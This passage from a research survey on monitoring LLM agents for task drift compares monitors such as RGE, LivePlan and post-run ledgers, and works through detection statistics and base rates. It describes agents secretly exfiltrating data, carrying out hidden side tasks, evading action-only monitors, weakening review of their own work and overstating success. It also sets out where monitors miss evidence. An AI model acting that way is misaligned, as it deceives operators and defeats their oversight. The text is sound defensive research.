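Other monitors did much worse than RGE on the drifting runs. Averaged over the three models and three kinds of task, RGE had an F1 of 86.2%. LLM judges that assessed safety scored 28.6% when shown one step, 32.3% when shown three and 29.5% when shown the completed record. Another system, MAS-Shield, reached 66.0% but raised alarms on almost 97% of good runs.

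More context evidently doesn't help a judge that is answering the wrong question. None of the judges had to decide whether the agent was still doing its authorised task, and an agent can stray from its task without doing anything unsafe. Until someone tests a plain LLM judge that reads the instruction and the run so far and decides whether the agent is still on task, it's unclear how much of RGE's advantage comes from the completion gaps, the form and the arithmetic.

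RGE also uses many tokens, about 32,000 to 37,000 per run or roughly 4,000 to 5,000 per step, whereas Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor only updates three facts.

### Runs that never visibly leave the task

In this test, each drifting run is paired with a good run that starts the same way, and the point where the two separate shows what went wrong. A pseudo-consistent run has no matching good run for comparison. An agent that rechecks a figure to be careful and one that rechecks it after the work is done can leave the same steps in the record.

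Desktop tasks usually have a visible end point. Once the volume slider is at its maximum, anyone reading the record can see that the task is finished. In the filings and hospital tasks, the agent mostly reads and reasons, and nothing in its surroundings changes when it has done enough. Across the nine combinations of model and task type, F1 on pseudo-consistent runs ranged from 0% to 98.4%, with a median of 18.2%.

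He and colleagues conclude that the environment limits what any monitor can detect from the instruction and the run, and that changing the threshold can't make up for the missing evidence. In their own tests, though, lower thresholds still helped. When they reduced all of RGE's thresholds by 40%, Qwen's F1 on pseudo-consistent runs rose from 18.2% to 42.1% in the hospital tasks and from 31.2% to 44.4% in the filings tasks. In the hospital tasks, RGE still missed most of the pseudo-consistent runs, but it caught 8 of 30 instead of 3, still without a false alarm on the 30 good runs.

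Better records would help more. He and colleagues suggest that environments report when a task is complete and where each piece of information came from. For example, a shop's refund system could mark each completed request as closed, so any further work on it would stand out.

### When the user changes the task

The authorised task can change during a run. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) uses "intent drift" to mean a change in the user's goal during a conversation, and counts an agent as successful if it meets the final goal.

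RGE treats an explicit change by the user as a new task, so it draws up new completion gaps and clears its memory. Merely asking for clarification doesn't raise the agent's deviation score.

This erases too much after a small change. If the refund agent's total had reached 0.6 and the user asked it to add a polite closing line to every email, the new task would presumably start at zero. The monitor could instead add a gap for the closing line and keep the rest of its record.

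### Storing a score or a graph

The Intent Drift Score, from the 2025 workshop paper *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment*, combines signals about a conversation's meaning, structure and timing into a single number. The score can't fall as the conversation gets longer, so an agent can't erase earlier drift by returning to the topic. Computing time grows in proportion to the length of the conversation, which makes the method practical for records of a million tokens.

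In tests on dialogue and planning tasks, the score correlated above 0.82 with human ratings and detected drift earlier than several alternatives. Two of these, BLEU and ROUGE, measure how many words a text shares with a reference text, so they were unlikely to detect a change of purpose. The correlation also doesn't give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Because the score never falls, if small measurement errors can raise it, long conversations will tend to score higher even when the agent keeps to its task.

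LivePlan, the monitor in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, stores a programming agent's run as a graph. Each distinct action or thought is a point, and arrows show their order. If the agent repeats an action, an arrow leads back to an earlier point, and repeated loops suggest that the agent is stuck. LivePlan also records the sequence of phases, such as searching the code, reproducing the bug, editing and testing.

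Fixed rules check for ten patterns. For five of them, including editing before locating the bug and submitting a fix without testing it, the rules block the agent's next action. For the other five, such as spending too long on one phase, the rules allow the action and add advice for the agent, either a standard message or a suggestion from a stronger language model.

The table shows how often agents fixed real software bugs in the Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro. The researchers did not measure how accurately LivePlan detected drift.

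| Agent's model | No monitor | LivePlan with standard messages only | Stronger model advises every five steps | Full LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 25.0% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 18.9% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.2% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

The stronger model's advice clearly matters, since standard messages alone brought much smaller gains. Giving advice only when the rules found a problem worked better than giving it every five steps, by 2 to 5 percentage points. In one run with advice at fixed intervals, the agent had just opened the file with the bug when the adviser wrongly concluded that the agent hadn't found it. The agent then kept searching for another five steps.

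LivePlan compares the run with a standard plan for fixing bugs, not with the user's request. An agent that searched, edited and tested in the right order could satisfy every rule while changing files the user wanted left alone. The graph is also less suited to repetitive jobs. A refund agent repeats the same few actions for every customer, so its graph would be full of loops even when it was doing its job properly.

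### A written account for later checks

Sometimes nobody knows the relevant rule until the run is over. The shop might replace "reasonable exceptions" with a 14-day maximum and then want to know which past refunds exceeded it. Nagarajan and colleagues designed a record for this purpose. One language model reads a completed run and writes a ledger, a chronological account of about 1,100 tokens that should include each action's recipients, amounts and results. The model writes it without access to the rules that will be checked later, and its instructions are to leave out judgements. Another model then reads the ledger and one rule, but not the original run, and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

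Nagarajan and colleagues tested this on 900 runs from three collections, using a 12-billion-parameter model to both write and read the ledgers. They compared this method with having the same model reread the full run for each rule. The ledger reader had a significantly higher AUC on four of eight sets of rules, and there was no significant difference on the other four.

In SHADE-Arena, the ledger also did better than a larger model on rules that combine several facts. SHADE-Arena is a collection of long office-style runs in which half the agents carry out a hidden side task.

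| Method | AUC, all four combined rules | AUC, no email to anyone the user didn't mention |
|---|---|---|
| 12-billion-parameter model, ledger | 0.777 | 0.840 |
| 12-billion-parameter model, full run | 0.706 | 0.591 |
| 31-billion-parameter model, full run | 0.713 | 0.630 |

Most of the improvement came from the email rule, which compares the agent's actions with the user's request, as RGE does, but only for one kind of detail. With the false-alarm rate limited to 10%, the ledger reader caught 60% of violations of the combined rules, while the larger model, reading the full runs, caught 45%.

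Ledgers also save tokens when an operator checks many rules separately. Eight checks on a SHADE-Arena run took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens, including those used to write the ledger, compared with 240,000 for rereading the run. For a single check, the ledger took slightly more tokens than rereading.

A short account seems to help the model find the relevant actions. When Nagarajan and colleagues added the complete log of tool calls back to the ledger, the AUC on the combined rules fell from 0.777 to 0.691. Rereading the run worked about as well as using the ledger when the model first listed the actions relevant to the rule, but it had to reread about 30,000 tokens for every check.

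Later checks cannot recover details that the writer leaves out of the ledger. Another version of the ledger, with fixed sections, reduced ten purchases to one line and dropped an amount that a spending limit depended on. It kept the recipient, amount or file together with the action in only 30% of cases, compared with 71% for the chronological version. Even the chronological version did poorly on runs where an agent operated a computer, with an AUC of 0.770 against 0.896 for rereading, because much of the evidence was in long files and command outputs. It also did worse on rules about the content of a message. In a telecom collection where customers could also use tools, the ledgers often did not record who had acted, which caused false alarms.

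Operators should therefore keep the original runs, as Nagarajan and colleagues recommend, and check them before making a serious decision. A ledger is also written after the run, so it can't be used to stop an agent unless someone adapts the method to write it during the run. Nobody has tested these ledgers on an agent that deliberately tries to keep evidence out of them.

### What the record leaves out

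RGE receives the user's instruction, the agent's actions and their results, but not its hidden reasoning. He et al. describe an agent that seems to be summarising emails while secretly sending information about them to an outside service. RGE cannot score that transmission if the log omits it, nor can it score unlogged changes that other programs make to the agent's environment.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that newer models can more often evade monitors that see only their actions, and can better control what their stated reasoning reveals.

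Access to a model's internal activity could supply some of the missing evidence. *Goal-Drift Probes* describes simple classifiers that use the numbers a language model computes as it works. In a text simulation of household tasks, with the small model Qwen2.5-7B as the agent, the classifiers predicted failed runs three steps in advance with an AUC of 0.989. However, they predicted task failure, not unauthorised actions. Operators who use another company's model also usually can't access its internal activity.

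A monitor doesn't have full access to the authorised task either. RGE infers it from the instruction, which may omit things the user considers obvious or has agreed elsewhere. The shop's owner may intend a "reasonable exception" to mean a few days, while the parsing model may interpret it as allowing a month. Showing the owner the list of completion gaps before the run would expose some misunderstandings, but a list of two to six items can't cover every exception in a refund queue.

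## How small a drift one run can reveal

Even a monitor that uses the right reference and adds up deviations correctly can miss drift, because one run contains few observations. Suppose an agent normally gets 80% of its answers right. Over 20 answers it averages 16 correct, but about 9% of the time it gets 13 or fewer by chance. A count of 13 is therefore not enough to be sure that the agent has become worse.

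In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Ali Şenol, a computer engineer at Tarsus University in Turkey, measured how serious this problem is.

### Accuracy over 100 turns

The main experiment used conversations of 100 turns, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply. Each user message reported events, such as a delivery to a warehouse, and asked a question whose answer depended on everything reported so far. A program computed the correct answer at every turn.

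Long conversations may also contain harder questions, so Şenol set the difficulty for each model in advance. The difficulty stayed constant in some conversations and changed at fixed turns in others. Each model went through 30 conversations in two versions, one with the full history, including its own replies, and one with only the newest message and a correct summary of the current state, such as the stock in each warehouse.

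| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Full history, turns 6–20 | Full history, turns 21–100 | Verified summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

Harder questions don't explain the collapse. In conversations where the questions stayed easy, accuracy after turn 20 was between 0.10 and 0.14 with the full history and between 0.82 and 0.86 with the summary.

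The cause is less clear, because the summary simultaneously shortened the text, removed the model's earlier replies and supplied a correct state. A separate experiment with 48 short maths problems isolated the effect of the replies. Keeping them in the record cut GPT-4o-mini's successes from 43 to 33 and Mistral-7B's from 17 to 3. Llama-4 Scout's successes fell from 46 to 41, but the drop was not statistically significant.

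These models are small or old, and the tasks are mostly arithmetic, so the size of the collapse is a poor guide to current agents. Even the hardest questions were too easy to test a stronger model, Gemma 4 31B. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. Replacing each model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" raised the final score by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the effect varied by task and model.

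Results for GPT-5 are mixed. In the medical conversations of *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), its score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 out of 100 after the first turn. *MIRAGE* (2026) varied the state of the conversation before a question, and GPT-5 used the right evidence under all three conditions in 76 of 100 cases.

### Wrong answers that look healthy

A monitor in real use rarely has access to the right answers. Şenol therefore tested three signals that can be measured without them. Consistency measures whether repeated attempts at a question give the same answer. Coherence measures whether neighbouring steps of the reasoning are free of contradictions, and stability measures whether repeated attempts use similar wording. Only GPT-4o-mini had complete data for all three.

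| Measure | Start of the conversation | End of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Suppose the model mistakes a delivery of 40 crates for one of 30. Every later attempt starts from that wrong count, so the attempts all reach the same wrong total through sound reasoning. All three signals compare the model's output only with itself, not with the stock in the warehouse.

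The decline also began at turn 1, so any baseline taken from the start would include part of it. A monitor that used GPT-4o-mini's first 20 turns as its baseline would treat an accuracy of 0.34 as normal, and about half of the total fall would already have happened.

Şenol meant to set the thresholds using conversations whose difficulty never changed, but accuracy collapsed in those too, so in most set-ups no accuracy threshold kept false alarms to 5%. The other signals caught at most 11% of the scheduled changes in difficulty.

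### The smallest detectable drop

Even a monitor that can check every answer perfectly can't reliably detect a drift below a certain size, which we can estimate roughly. Suppose it checks one answer from each of the last $W$ turns of $m$ runs, for a total of $n = mW$ answers. Each is correct with probability $p_0$ before the drift and $p_1$ after it. If the answers are independent, the share of correct answers has a standard deviation of $\sigma_0/\sqrt{n}$ before the drift and $\sigma_1/\sqrt{n}$ after it, where $\sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$.

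The monitor raises an alarm when the share falls below a threshold $k$. To keep the false-alarm rate at $\alpha$, it needs

$$k = p_0 - z_{1-\alpha}\frac{\sigma_0}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $z_q$ is the point on a standard normal curve with a share $q$ of the curve below it. To catch the drift with probability $\beta$, the threshold must also be far enough above the new average:

$$k \ge p_1 + z_\beta\frac{\sigma_1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

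Both conditions can hold only if the drop, $\delta = p_0 - p_1$, satisfies

$$\delta \ge \frac{z_{1-\alpha}\,\sigma_0 + z_\beta\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt{mW}}.$$

Take one run, a normal accuracy of 80%, a window of 20 turns, 5% false alarms and 80% detection. A drop of 0.24 would bring accuracy down to 0.56, and the right-hand side is then

$$\frac{1.645 \times 0.4 + 0.842 \times 0.496}{\sqrt{20}} \approx 0.24.$$

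With one run, the agent has to fall from 16 correct answers in 20 to about 11 before the monitor detects the drop four times out of five. With six runs, the smallest detectable drop in accuracy is about 0.10, and with eighteen it is about 0.05.

The normal curve is only a rough fit for 20 answers. An exact calculation shows that, to keep false alarms below 5%, the monitor must flag a run only when 12 or fewer answers are correct. This raises the smallest drift one run can reveal to about 0.27.

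Because of the square root, detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many observations. The figures in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) follow the same rule. Detecting a 2-point improvement in an agent's benchmark score takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

A short run without an alarm is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark that puts agents through psychology experiments, allots six trials to a test that needs about fifty to detect a preference that shows in 68% of choices, where chance would give 50%.

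One run can reveal a much smaller drift in behaviour that is rare in healthy runs. If an agent normally breaks a certain rule in 1% of its steps, two breaches in 20 steps are enough for an alarm, and the monitor would detect a rise to about 14% four times out of five. If a healthy agent never breaks the rule, one breach is enough. The bound of 0.24 doesn't apply to such breaches because Şenol measured accuracy, which varies a lot even when nothing is wrong.

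Measuring the size of a deviation also helps. Suppose again that ordinary refund exceptions average 5 days past the limit, with a standard deviation of 5 days. With eight exceptions, a monitor could reliably detect a rise of about 4.4 days in the average. The refund agent's eight exceptions averaged 13 days past the limit, 8 more than usual, so this drift was large enough to detect.

### Checking after every turn

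The figure of 0.24 assumes that the monitor checks once, but a live monitor checks after every turn, which makes 67 checks from turn 34 to turn 100. The 20-turn windows ending at turns 34, 54, 74 and 94 don't overlap, so if each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, those four alone would raise at least one in about 19% of healthy runs.

A safe correction is to divide the 5% among all 67 checks, which raises $z_{1-\alpha}$ from 1.645 to about 3.18. The smallest detectable drop then rises from 0.24 to 0.38 for one run, and is 0.15 for six runs and 0.09 for eighteen. The correction is stricter than necessary because neighbouring windows share 19 of their 20 turns and tend to raise false alarms together. But if one mistake makes the next more likely, 20 answers contain less information than the 20 independent answers used in the formula.

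Sadhuka and colleagues show that an uncorrected monitor can exceed its intended false-alarm rate. On one set of questions, they allowed false alarms on 40% of successful runs and stopped a run whenever its step score fell below the matching threshold. The actual false-alarm rate was 60%, though some of the excess may have come from inaccurate scores. Their method kept the rate to 31% and caught 78% of the unsuccessful runs, compared with 84% for the uncorrected scores.

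### What the detectors caught

To test detectors without the early collapse, Şenol used the conversations with verified summaries, where only the scheduled changes in difficulty remained. A CUSUM that tracked average accuracy over 20 turns caught 6 of 18 changes within 33 turns with Llama-3 70B, and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A rule based on coherence raised alarms in 11 of the 18 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but it also raised false alarms in 6 of the 12 unchanged conversations with Llama and 3 of the 12 with Gemma.

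This CUSUM failed partly because its design prevented it from raising an alarm before turn 40. After seeing the results, Şenol tried a version that compared each turn with the first 30. It caught 14 of 18 changes with Llama and 15 of 18 with Gemma. But it also raised false alarms in 3 of the 12 unchanged Llama conversations, because its thresholds came from GPT-4o-mini. The same method applied to coherence caught at most 8 of 18 changes with any model, usually later than the accuracy version did.

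Simulated streams of right and wrong answers allow a cleaner comparison with the formula. Accuracy started at 0.80 and dropped at turn 34 or 51.

| Runs pooled | Formula, one check | Formula, 67 checks | Simulated detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.38 | About 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 18 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

The scheduled changes in the real conversations lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3, so a detector watching one conversation had little chance.

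The simulated detectors probably did worse than the formula for two reasons. First, the formula assumes that every turn in the window comes after the change. Ten turns after a change, half of a 20-turn window still comes from before it, so the average shows only half the drop. Second, Şenol set each threshold from 12 healthy streams. One false alarm in 12 is 8%, so the threshold had to be high enough to avoid a false alarm on any of them, and a single unlucky stream could raise it.

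A longer stream gives a detector more time to detect drift, but the delay before it raises an alarm can be longer than a whole run. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), a small model's error rate passed the permitted level at time 280, and the two monitors raised their alarms at about 500 and 530.

### Pooling runs

An operator with many similar runs can pool them. When Şenol pooled the real conversations six at a time, a CUSUM on accuracy detected all three kinds of scheduled change with both Llama and Gemma. On the two unchanged groups for each model, it raised one false alarm with one model and none with the other.

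Two groups say almost nothing about the false-alarm rate. If $n$ healthy groups produce no alarm, the true rate could still be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

with 95% confidence. That is 78% for two groups and 22% for twelve. It takes 59 groups to bring the figure down to 5%, or 354 healthy conversations in groups of six.

Pooling measurements can reveal very small shifts if they are steady. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) describes an experiment on an online platform in which one category made up about 3.8% of the content shown to users. A change to the platform reduced that share by about 0.16 percentage points. A single measurement with a language model couldn't detect the difference, but combining the daily results made it clear.

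Pooling finds a tendency that many runs share. All six conversations in a group became harder at the same turn, so their drops lined up. Real runs may drift at different times, or only one may drift, and the average doesn't identify which one.

Pooling makes a single bad run harder to notice. If one run in six drifts, the average falls by only a sixth of that run's drop. By the same formula, with one check, the run's accuracy would have to fall by about 0.55 for the monitor to detect it reliably, compared with 0.24 if the monitor looked at that run alone. In a group of eighteen, the monitor would miss even a run that got every answer wrong about a third of the time.

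An operator therefore needs to look at single runs as well. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) checked 220 runs of a simulated auditing system, both individually and against each other, in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*. Monitors that compared documents within a run mostly found minor faults that recurred in the same form. Monitors that compared whole runs raised far fewer alarms, but 24% of those alarms concerned critical problems.

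Their within-run monitors also had too few observations. They measured how many standard deviations each document was from the average of its run, which typically contained about ten documents. With exactly ten documents, none can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the average, because an extreme value also increases the standard deviation. The timing monitor had an alarm threshold of 3, so it could never raise an alarm in a run of that size.

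Another approach is to search for the same event across runs instead of averaging a score. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that sorts millions of agent steps into groups of similar ones and lets a person or an AI agent look up the runs containing each kind. This identifies the runs, but only for behaviour distinctive enough to form a group. A refund issued 28 days past the limit may be grouped with one issued 2 days past it.

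Runs are also less informative if they resemble each other. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) treats all the agents in one run as a single observation, because they share a history and influence one another. In pilot data for *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), counting three models' reviews of the same code as independent gave an apparently significant result ($p = 0.044$). The result was no longer significant ($p = 0.19$) after grouping the reviews by code change.

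If the results of any two runs have a correlation of $\rho$, then $m$ runs are worth only

$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, eighteen runs are worth fewer than seven.

An operator worried about one run can get more observations by restarting copies of the agent from the same point in the record. Twenty copies would show what the agent tends to do after that history. The monitor still has to compare their answers with something outside the history, such as a verified state or the answers of a fresh copy, because all twenty may repeat the same mistake.

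### When drift is rare

Even if a monitor achieves 80% detection and a 5% false-alarm rate per run, the usefulness of its alarms depends on how many runs drift. The real rate of slow drift is unknown, so the base rates in this table are invented. Each row covers 10,000 runs.

| Share of runs that drift | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
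| 2% | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |

If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, the last row means about 85 hours of work to find eight drifting runs.

Real coding sessions suggest that the lower rows are more relevant than the first. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organisation Transluce, used an LLM judge to look for two kinds of misbehaviour in 8,600 sessions. It found severe cases of agents weakening the review of their work in 1.9% of sessions and of agents overstating their success in 1.8%. These cases don't necessarily involve gradual drift. Almost half of the severe cases of weakened review came from one user, so that rate may be lower for most users.

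Test results can look better than this because test sets contain a higher share of bad runs. The LLM judge in *StepShield* (2026) caught 95.4% of rogue runs with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. Since 8.1% of the test runs were rogue, about 60% of its alarms were correct. If only 2% of the runs had been rogue, about 26% of its alarms would have been correct.

People often overlook this effect, a mistake that *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calls "base rate neglect". A reviewer who hears that a monitor has a 5% false-alarm rate may assume that 95% of its alarms are right.

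A stricter threshold reduces the reviewers' work. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and drift in 1% of runs, the monitor would raise about 10 false alarms for every 80 correct ones. But the smallest drop it could reliably detect in a single run with 67 checks would rise from 0.38 to about 0.46. To confirm a false-alarm rate that low, the operator would need about 3,000 healthy runs without an alarm.
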